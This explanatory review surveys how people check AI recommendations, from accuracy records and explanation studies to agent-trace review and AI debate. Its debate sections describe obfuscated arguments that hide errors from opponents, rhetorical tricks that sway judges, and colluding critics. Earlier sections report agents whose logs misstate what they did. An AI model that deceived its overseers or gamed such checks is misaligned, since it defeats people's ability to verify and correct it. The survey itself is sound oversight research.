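Staff can only update a record of accuracy if they find out which recommendations were right, and acting on a recommendation often prevents them from finding out. Suppose a bank's software flags 100 payments out of 10,000 as fraudulent. The bank blocks all 100 and allows the rest, 20 of which later prove to be fraudulent. The bank knows that 99.8% of the payments it allowed were honest, but customer complaints are its only evidence of whether 90 of the blocked payments were fraudulent or only ten.

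The bank could let a random sample of small flagged payments through and see what happens. A hospital can't withhold urgent treatment from a random sample of patients to test its software, and a military has no comparable way to learn what would have happened if it had left a building standing. Both need to investigate afterwards, using evidence other than the original recommendation.

Some predictions help cause the outcome they predict. If software predicts that a patient will die and staff stop intensive treatment, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction. Treatment can instead hide a risk, as in the pneumonia records, where extra care kept asthma patients alive and made asthma look safe. A record can also mislead if it counts a recommendation as correct whenever a reviewer agreed. A team that approved every recommendation without reading it would then report 100% accuracy.

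Meehl's test has the same problem. When a neurologist rejects a recommended transfer, nobody finds out how the patient would have done at the specialist centre, so the hospital cannot easily tell whether the rejection was a mistake. Randomised trials, such as the Houston stroke trial, avoid much of this problem by comparing whole workflows with and without the system. But trials take time, and the system may have changed by the end.

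### The right prediction and the wrong act

Even when a system's predictions have always been right, people can disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma, who defend trusting reliable algorithms, give the example of software that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and many of the babies would never become ill. Both groups believe the software and think they are putting safety first.

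Suppose the software correctly puts a baby's risk at 15%. A doctor who thinks early treatment does nine times as much good as needless antibiotics do harm should treat the baby, by the same calculation as for a stroke transfer. A doctor who thinks it does only three times as much good should wait. More accurate software would not settle their disagreement.

Durán and Jongsma conclude that a reliable process can justify doctors in believing a result without justifying them in acting on it. In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

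A system's record also depends on how people score it. Once they choose a scoring rule, the best decision follows mechanically, which Recht calls "metrical determinism". A system scored on how long patients live could have an outstanding record and still give bad advice to a patient who cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma suggest that software should rank several suitable treatments instead of offering one, so that doctor and patient can discuss the choice.

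### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

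Petrov had reasons to doubt this particular alarm. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed a launch.

A rough calculation supports him. If an alarm had a 1% chance of being real, and a report of only five missiles was 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, the chance of a real attack would be about one in 5,000. These numbers are invented, and the 1% figure should be higher because relations between the two countries were very tense that month. But the example shows how one detail of a case can matter more than anything in the detector's record.

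Petrov's one correct judgement does not show that a human should always have the last word. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, a single correct judgement is compatible at the 95% standard with an officer who would be right only 5% of the time. The case is also famous because it turned out well. Petrov later said that he had been far from certain, and his argument about numbers would have been wrong if the enemy had planned to open with a few missiles. To find out whether officers' doubts are generally worth acting on, researchers would also have to count the times officers doubted real warnings, for instance in exercises.

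### What a record justifies

A record does justify a starting level of trust for a stated class of cases. London recommends treating AI systems somewhat like drugs, with clear labels for the uses they have been tested for and repeated audits as conditions change. A useful label for stroke software would go beyond "95% accurate" and give the version, the type of scan, the kind of hospital and patient, and the number and dates of the test cases.

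The reviewer can then combine that starting point with evidence about the specific case. A 95% record for the right class means odds of 19 to 1 that the recommendation is correct. An independent check that is right 90% of the time might contradict it. That result is nine times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right, so the odds fall to 19 to 9, and the recommendation still has a 68% chance of being right. If the check is right 99% of the time, the chance falls to 16%.

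If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, the reviewer should therefore follow the system after the weaker check and overrule it after the stronger one. If accepting wrong advice is more than about twice as bad, the weaker check is enough to overrule the system.

The calculation holds only if the check is independent, which is hard to guarantee. Littlewood and Strigini report that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some problems are harder than others. A second reader may also struggle with a blurred scan that the software misread.

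## What kinds of dialogue help a person question a recommendation?

Questioning an AI system helps most when its answers point to something the person can check elsewhere. When the answers only add arguments, people tend to become more confident in the recommendation without getting better at judging whether it is right, although at least one structured form of discussion did better than this pattern suggests. Most of the evidence comes from small experiments on tasks like mazes, loan applications and meal photographs.

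Designers have tried several ways of presenting AI advice:

| Design | What the person sees | What the person has to do | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | "Transfer this patient" | Accept or reject it | Very little, unless the person checks |
| Explanation | The recommendation and reasons for it | Judge whether the reasons hold | Reading, and checking where possible |
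| Prompt to think first | The case, then the recommendation | Answer or wait before seeing the advice | Forming a first view |
| Attention signal | "Look at this one" | Work out what to do | Solving the case unaided |
| Evaluative AI | Evidence for and against each option | Pick options to examine, then decide | Weighing the evidence |
| Devil's advocate | Objections to the favoured option | Answer them or change course | Testing each objection |
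| Free conversation | Replies to any question | Think of good questions | Typing, reading and following up |

### When explanations help

An explanation is useful when checking it is easier than doing the task. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. If software reports only that there is a way out, the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall.

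Suppose solving a maze takes ten minutes, following a route takes two, and the software is right 80% of the time. Someone who checks every route, and solves only the mazes where the route fails, spends an average of 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 minutes. In general, if solving takes *s* minutes, checking takes *v* and the software is wrong with probability *q*, checking first saves time when

*v* + *qs* < *s*, or *v* < (1 − *q*)*s*.

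*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested the idea on 340 people. Participants chose between a maze's four exits with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong. Seeing the route reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), but made no clear difference on the small or medium ones. The result for small mazes is unsurprising, because people can solve them easily without a route, but the researchers had expected a benefit on the medium ones.

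Fok and Weld also compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was true even without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published.

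Most of the explanations that failed showed which factors had influenced the software. For example, a program that judges hotel reviews might highlight the words that made a review look fake. A reader may spot a mistake if the highlighted words are absurd, but sensible highlights don't show that the review is fake.

Some answers are also harder to check than others. A neurologist can check a claimed clot by looking at the marked spot on an angiogram, but checking "no clot" means searching all the vessels.

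### Thinking before the advice appears

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to cut the carbohydrates in photographed meals by replacing one ingredient. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to think first, for instance by giving their own answer or waiting for the suggestion to appear. These were the results when the AI was wrong:

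| | Followed the wrong suggestion | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation | 64% | 8% |
| Prompt to think first | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The prompts helped, but people who saw a wrong suggestion still did much worse than people who saw none. Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient about 57% of the time with the AI, whether or not they were prompted, and 42% without the AI. The prompts therefore reduced over-reliance while keeping the average benefit of the advice. They also take time, as they did in Swaroop's timed puzzles.

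An attention signal tells a person that a moment is critical without advising them what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. At critical moments, software told players the best move in some games and only that the moment was critical in others. Players did better with either kind of help than with none.

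Telling players the move helped them more at that moment, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Players who received only the alert thought harder and played better afterwards. The alert alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move, while weaker players benefited less.

Good advice can backfire if the person doesn't know what to do next. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the best chess move is best only if the player continues with the best play, which the person may not manage. They propose choosing advice according to how well the particular person is likely to continue. A hospital might similarly prefer a slightly less effective treatment that its night staff can monitor safely.

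Few systems in hospitals or armies are likely to recognise critical moments as well as a chess program does. If a system misses some of these moments, people may take the absence of an alert as reassurance, as reportedly happened with Maven. An alert also helps only if the person has time to think. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot who is about to collide with another aircraft and needs an instruction instead.

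### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) proposes a different role for software, which he calls evaluative AI. The software may rule out unlikely options but need not recommend one. A doctor could choose a possible diagnosis, and the software would list the evidence for and against it.

Two early tests had different results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people were more accurate with this approach than with recommendations and over-relied less, though they rejected slightly more correct answers. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no clear improvement. In that experiment, the evidence stayed hidden until people asked for it, and they made little use of it; a reviewer in a hurry would probably open even less.

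In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. People took an average of 29 seconds when they saw only a recommendation and 49 seconds when they could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Accuracy was about the same, but those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present.

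To measure this, let *H* be the share of real themes a person accepts and *F* the share of false ones. *Z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

*d*′ measures how well the person tells real themes from false ones, and *c* measures how much evidence they need to accept one. A reviewer who accepts 80% of real themes and 20% of false ones has a *d*′ of about 1.7 and a *c* of 0. Another who accepts 90% of real themes and 34% of false ones has the same *d*′ but a *c* of −0.43. If the question were whether a building is a military target, the second reviewer would confirm more real targets but also mistake more civilian buildings, such as schools, for targets.

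People's threshold for accepting a theme fell most when the recommendation came with an explanation. When they saw evidence without a recommendation, it was about the same as for people with no AI. A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse, since people without AI were very reluctant to accept a theme. But nobody in the experiment had decided to lower it, and an institution that tracked only accuracy would not notice the change.

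In another approach, the assistant comments on the person's own reasoning. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, had 21 people build an investment portfolio with two assistants. One recommended funds, while the other asked users to write down their plan and reasons, then inserted comments into the text. The comments led to slightly better decisions, but the recommendations took less effort and offered more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred.

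Reicherts and colleagues also describe a study of pilots by Zhang's team. Pilots mainly struggled to combine information from several sources, so software that highlighted problems at nearby airports was useful even when it did not recommend one. Pilots accepted these highlights more readily than recommendations and over-relied on them less. They decided faster when they had both kinds of help.

### Devil's advocates

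A devil's advocate argues against whatever a person or group currently favours. Reicherts and colleagues describe how Chiang's team used a language model in this role in group decisions, challenging either the AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion. In another experiment they describe, software showed individuals the features of a text that counted against their chosen answer. This had both advantages and disadvantages compared with a plain recommendation, and the task was simple.

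When software objects to every recommendation, an objection alone is no evidence that the recommendation is wrong. Its usefulness depends on its content. If the objection is "the patient's kidney function may be poor," a doctor can look that up, but "the benefits may be overstated" mostly leads to a longer discussion.

The more accurate the original system is, the more often the devil's advocate objects to correct advice. Someone who finds even a few of those objections convincing could easily do more harm than good. In a formal debate, by contrast, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

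### Human-AI Deliberation

Someone who disagrees with a recommendation may disagree with only part of the reasoning behind it. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, designed a procedure for finding that part. They tried it on graduate admissions, with users predicting whether a US university would accept an applicant. It has four steps:

1. The user gives a weight to each factor, such as grades, test scores or recommendation letters. A weight of −5 for grades means that they lower the applicant's chance by five percentage points.
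2. The screen shows the weights from a statistical model beside the user's and points out large differences. In the test, a large difference was 15 points.
3. The user and the software discuss those factors. The user types a reason or a question. A language model identifies the type of argument, looks up relevant facts in the data, such as how the applicant's grades compare with others', and writes a reply.
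4. Either side can update. The user can change any weight, and the software adjusts its own.

The software's new weight for a factor is

[(1 − *U*) × *A* + *S* × *H*] / (1 − *U* + *S*),

where *A* is its old weight and *H* is the user's. *U* is the software's uncertainty and *S* the strength of the user's argument, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the software gives grades +13, the user gives them −5, and *U* is 0.4. A fairly strong argument, with an *S* of 0.6, moves the software to +4, halfway between the two. A weak one, with an *S* of 0.2, moves it only to +8.5.

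The language model scores the user's argument on nine criteria, including clarity and logic as well as evidence. A well-written argument based on a false claim could therefore change the software's output.

In the test, 153 people who had been admitted to US graduate programmes each judged four applicants. Some worked alone, some gave an answer and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and the rest used the full procedure.

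| | Alone | Explanation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | – | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 65% | 47% |
| Right advice rejected | – | 29% | 32% |
| Median time per decision | 23 s | 33 s | 236 s |

The accuracy of people working alone fell between that of people who read explanations and people who deliberated, and was not clearly different from either. Deliberation clearly reduced over-reliance. People who deliberated also rejected slightly more good advice, but that could be chance. Deliberation took seven times as long as reading an explanation, so a reviewer could make about 109 decisions an hour with explanations but only 15 with deliberation.

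Ma and colleagues chose hard cases, on which the AI was right only about half the time. Resisting such poor advice made sense, and people who deliberated typically moved their estimate only 8.5% of the way towards the AI's, compared with 54% for those who saw an explanation. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same resistance would lead people to discount mostly good advice. Ma and colleagues suggest using the procedure for cases that are difficult for both people and AI.

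The discussion did reveal biases that an accuracy figure would hide. The model added 11 points for American applicants and subtracted four for Asian applicants. Of the 48 people who deliberated, 15 identified biases in it, and one asked why an applicant's country should matter at all.

### Losing a correct doubt

A fluent system can persuade a person to drop a justified doubt. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) provides worrying evidence of this from an experiment in which 306 people judged ten loan applications with an AI that was right 70% of the time. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. Some saw only the advice, while others could also explore explanations on a dashboard or through a chat.

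| | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right | Correct overall | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Language-model chat | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

People who chatted with the language model gave up almost nine in ten of their correct first answers when the AI's advice contradicted them. They took nearly three times as long as people who saw only the advice but were no more accurate overall. They also understood less about which factors drove the AI's predictions than people who used the dashboard or the scripted chat. A second scripted chat, which encouraged users to evaluate the evidence, gave results similar to the first.

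The dashboard alone halved the share of correct answers that people kept, so much of the damage came from having explanations at all. The language model made it worse, although its designers built it to explain the AI's advice and did not tell it to persuade people. One likely cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. The explanations also gave users no independent way to find out whether an applicant would repay.

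A professional's doubt may be correct but hard to put into words. A nurse might notice that a patient looks worse without being able to say why, and a fluent system will have a reply to almost anything the nurse says. If the nurse loses the argument, that is only weak evidence that the doubt was mistaken, because the system could probably have argued just as well against a correct doubt.

Ma's deliberation procedure had the opposite effect on over-reliance, even though it also used a language model. Users had to commit to a weight for every factor before they saw the AI's weights, and the AI could revise its position when they disagreed. The chat in the loan experiment was mainly for asking the AI to explain its recommendation. These design differences may explain the different results, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks and in how often the AI was right.

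### Reviewing the work of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching several websites and comparing prices. They usually leave a trace, a record of what they did and why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people use these traces.

In the first study, 12 people used an agent to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent's most common error was estimating the youth price when it could not find it. This happened six times, and users noticed only three times.

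The team then designed a clearer display that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Another 12 people each reviewed four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. When they spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the trace, too small a difference to mean much with so few people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

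People across the studies often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still contain a wrong price or date. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the new display's green ticks added to the false confidence, because a tick appeared even when the agent had wrongly marked a requirement complete.

Showing people the original source may work better. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that opens the live web pages behind an agent's answer, with the same filters applied and the evidence highlighted. A user who sees that the agent searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit can correct the location immediately. The fourteen participants took 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with the tool and 168 seconds with ordinary links. When the agent was wrong, they reached the right answer 68% of the time with the tool and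 61% with links. The time saving is clear, but the gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

The evidence that would expose a mistake is often already in the trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. No agent acted on it in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs.

It can be difficult to judge from a trace whether an AI agent has already checked its work. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people read the same 40 traces and labelled whether the agent had verified its work. Their agreement scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A line in a trace saying that the agent checked its answer is therefore weak evidence that it did.

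Precise references shorten the search for evidence. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a tool for lawyers that links facts in a summary to the page and line of the witness's testimony, in transcripts that average about 3,760 lines. In one example, a summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited lines mention only the amount, not life insurance. A lawyer can see this in seconds. The researchers have not yet reported a test with users.

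### Do the stated reasons match what the system did?

A system's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its output. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several studies warning that explanations from generative AI may not be faithful.

In their own study, one user asked an agent to order a pizza and some side dishes. The log falsely showed that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the user believed it, but the cart contained only two. In *HANSEL*, the language model that picked out evidence sometimes treated its own reasoning as text on the page. A person can check what an agent did or what was on a page, but a claim about why a model preferred one answer is much harder to check.

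Fok and Weld argue that, for a decision about a single case, it largely doesn't matter whether an explanation is faithful to how the software reached its answer. A route that leads out of the maze is correct however the software found it. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong answer. If Maven's output had included an accurate explanation that it was relying on a database entry for the Minab site, the entry would still have been out of date.

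This argument works when the person can verify the answer. If they can't, they may use the stated reasons to decide how far to trust the system, so it matters whether those reasons are the ones the system actually used. Ma and colleagues limited this problem by making their language model's replies agree with the statistical model's weights. But those weights came from SHAP, a common method for estimating how much each factor contributed to a prediction, and Fok and Weld note that such methods only approximate a model's reasoning.

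A user can test some stated reasons by changing the input. Suppose software recommends intensive care and lists a patient's low blood pressure as the reason. The doctor could enter a normal blood pressure and see whether the recommendation changes. If it stays the same, the stated reason was at best incomplete. If it changes, blood pressure did affect the recommendation, though the software may still have given it too much weight.

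### Two minutes to question a recommendation

In an invented case, a woman arrives at a small hospital with a stroke, and software recommends a clot-dissolving drug. The doctor has two minutes to decide. The drug can cause dangerous bleeding, especially in someone who has recently taken a blood thinner, but according to the software's summary, she takes none.

The doctor asks which record shows this, and the software cites a medication list from the patient's family doctor. The doctor asks how old the list is and learns that it was last updated 14 months ago. The doctor then asks what would change the advice, and the software answers that a blood thinner taken in the past two days would. Getting these answers takes about 20 seconds.

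The doctor spends ten seconds opening the list to confirm the date, then asks the patient's daughter about any newer medicines. The daughter finds a packet of blood thinners in her mother's handbag and says her mother took one at breakfast. After about a minute, the doctor knows the recommendation relied on a false assumption and has another minute to call a specialist.

Now suppose the doctor asks whether the software is sure, and it reports 94% confidence. The doctor asks why the benefit outweighs the risk. The software explains that brain tissue dies with every minute of delay and that early treatment improves recovery. The doctor then asks whether it has considered bleeding. It replies that it has, and that the risk is acceptable because the patient takes no blood thinners. Every answer is relevant and most are true, but when the two minutes run out, the doctor has read a good argument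 for treatment that doesn't apply to this patient.

The first set of questions worked because each answer gave the doctor something to check outside the software. They could still have failed if the daughter had been absent, or if the error had been in a fact the doctor never asked about. Asking the software what would change its advice reduces the second risk because it can bring up a fact the doctor had not thought of. The software may still leave out something important.

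It also helps to ask what information the system has that the doctor doesn't. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described an experiment in which people read chest X-rays with AI help. They treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, even though both came from the same image. When the AI was uncertain, they did worse with it than without it.

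## Can two opposing AIs make a hard recommendation quick to judge?

In principle, two AI systems that argue against each other can reduce a calculation of a trillion steps to a single step for a person to check. In experiments with human judges, however, debate only sometimes helps people find the right answer. They still make many mistakes, and persuasive wording can sway them.

### Why checking can be cheaper than solving

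Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes only a few seconds. The claim that 8,051 is prime is harder to check, because the obvious method is to try every possible factor. An opponent who thinks the claim is false can make it easy to check by naming 83, since one division shows that 83 is a factor.

Similarly, an opponent that disputes a finding of "no clot" can mark one spot on the scan for the neurologist to check. If a capable opponent looks hard for a clot and can't point to one, that is some evidence that there isn't one.

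Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018. Two systems argue for different answers, and a judge who may know much less than either picks the winner. They proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. If developers reward the winner, the systems should learn to argue honestly, provided that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. A hospital or an army could also use a debate to examine a single recommendation, with one system defending it and the other attacking it.

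*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function line by line. Its opponent disputes one line, which relies on a library of shared code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the installed version is different from the one documented. A person can then check the version number without reading the rest of the program.

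### Cross-examination, step by step

Suppose software adds up 1,000 payments and reports a total. In a cross-examination, the software records the running total after every payment. An opponent then either accepts the result or disputes one line. The judge checks only whether the previous total plus that line's payment gives the new total.

If the reported total is wrong, at least one line must contain a wrong addition, and an honest opponent can win by pointing to it. If every line is right, the judge will find that any line a dishonest opponent disputes is correct.

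Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove how little the judge has to read. They represent a computation as a network of gates, each of which takes two yes-or-no values and produces one. One system writes down the output of every gate, and its opponent names a gate that it thinks is wrong. For a computation with *s* gates, the judge reads:

1. the number of the disputed gate, which takes log₂(*s*) bits;
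2. the claimed output of that gate, which is one bit;
3. the two values that went into it, which are two bits.

For a computation of *s* steps, the judge reads log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, so doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit. The judge reads 13 bits for about a thousand steps, 23 for about a million, and 43 for 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion. Five typed characters hold roughly as much information as those 43 bits.

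No procedure of this kind can do much better. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to look next, so the verdict of a judge who reads ℓ bits can depend on only about 2^ℓ places. If an answer depends on a million separate facts, the judge has to read at least 20 bits.

Only the judge saves work. One system still has to write out a trillion values, and the other has to find the mistake among them. The theorem also measures the judge's work in bits rather than minutes. Checking a logic gate is instant, but a "step" in a medical argument might be "this shadow is a clot", which could take a specialist some time to check.

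### What the proof assumes

The judge must be able to settle a single disputed step reliably, because the verdict depends on that step. A judge who gets 10% of disputed steps wrong will get about 10% of these debates wrong, even if the rest of the procedure is sound.

The proof also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest opponent never misses an error. A real opponent might miss one, especially if it is a copy of the system it is checking. It could also deliberately let an error pass.

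Finally, the question has to break into steps that clearly follow from one another. A drug dose calculated from weight and kidney function does this well, unlike a nurse's impression that a patient looks worse.

### Errors that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can exploit an opponent's limited computing power. Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020. For example, if a very large number is the product of two secret primes, a quick test shows that it has factors, but there is no known efficient way to find them.

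The dishonest debater claims the number is prime. It divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. It picks a range, the debater splits that range into ten smaller ones, and so on. Unless the opponent guesses right every time, they end up at a number that isn't a factor, and the dishonest debater wins.

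Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that arguments like this also appeared in earlier experiments without anyone planning them. A deadline probably makes them more likely, because an opponent with 30 seconds can miss an error that it would have found in an hour.

Their remedy, prover-estimator debate, doesn't require the opponent to find the error. One system, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then pick a part whose estimate it disputes and state whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen part until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

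Suppose an argument depends on 100 parts all being true, but one is false and neither system knows which. The estimator can call each part 99% likely while giving the whole argument almost no chance of being right. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate for it is off by only one percentage point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it exposes, so it gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it.

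But some correct arguments lose as well. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), uses an example about published research to explain why. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and a system reports that 66 do. If the claim is actually false, at most 49 studies support it, so at least 17 of the 66 reports must be wrong. An opponent that checks ten of the 66 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong report.

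If the system instead reports that exactly 50 studies support the claim, a single misreported study makes that count wrong, and checking one study at random has only a one in 50 chance of finding the error. Under the protocol in that paper, the opponent can win by showing that an argument is this fragile. An honest system then has to find a sturdier argument or lose despite being right. That may be acceptable for a strike that can wait a day, but not for a patient who needs treatment now.

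The search also gets longer when the parts have parts of their own. With a one in four chance of picking a false part at each of three levels, a single attempt has a one in 64 chance of reaching the flaw, and it takes about 190 attempts to have a 95% chance. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if the only way to learn what a person would decide is to ask them. Software with a good model of the person's judgement could make 190 attempts quickly, but the search would be slow if a person had to settle every one.

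The newer protocol does have the advantage of giving a guarantee for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate protects against false arguments on average over many questions. Someone making a high-stakes decision about one patient or one building needs a guarantee for that particular question.

### How well people judge debates

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges difficult questions about science-fiction stories the judges had not read. For each question, two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers. Many of the debaters belonged to a university debating team. They could show the judge short quotations from the story, which software confirmed were genuine.

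The comparison was consultancy, in which the judge can question a single expert who argues for one answer. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and the judges saw only 3.5% of the story.

Judges' accuracy no longer clearly differed between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and did not engage much with its opponent's arguments. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, which made dishonest consultants easier to catch. Current models argue far better, so consultancy may be more dangerous now than it was in this experiment.

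The more recent *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants in total. People chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific topic, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror-image molecules. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy that argued for a single answer (consultancy), and chose again. The main debate result comes from 92 people and the consultancy result from 80.

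| | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58, 68 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57, 73 |

Debate moved 19 people from the wrong answer to the right one and four from the right answer to the wrong one. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate, much like the language-model chat about loan applications.

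The improvement with debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above a coin toss. The debate group also started lower and had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be chance with so few people. So the experiment shows that debate helped these judges, but it is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy.

Combining judges' votes improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Confidence was a useful signal, but judges who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were still wrong a quarter of the time.

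### Tricks and prior beliefs

A debate can only favour the truth if judges respond to the evidence more than to the presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people and 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick: leading with memorable information, using faulty logic, adding jargon or writing more.

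On average, the tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. If 60% of judges would otherwise have picked the culprit, a trick by the wrong side would reduce that to about 51%. The experiment was too small to show whether any particular trick worked.

Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical trick might be less effective. However, the tricks came from instructions, and a system trained through thousands of debates could discover more effective ones.

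Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was fixed for each of the four stories, so some of this gap may come from the stories themselves. An institution that uses debates should probably still vary the order.

Judges who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive. This suggests that a screen directing every judge's attention to physical evidence could help. Better judges may simply notice physical evidence more, but the screen would be easy to test.

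Judges also bring beliefs about the system. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and could question an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

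People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, and neither group was more accurate than the AI. The difference between the groups could be due to chance overall, but reading both arguments clearly helped on questions where the AI was wrong.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers saw an AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. They were right about 74% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always accepted the AI's answer. The research made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. A list of AI-written questions to investigate didn't help either. Access to outside evidence is therefore not enough if people can't tell which evidence would expose the error. A good opposing AI might help them identify it, but this experiment did not include one.

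### Using another AI as the judge

If people are too slow, a second option is for an AI to judge the debate and pass only the difficult cases to them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Sometimes the judge heard only from the model that had produced the answer, and sometimes a critic also examined the answer and argued that it was right or wrong.

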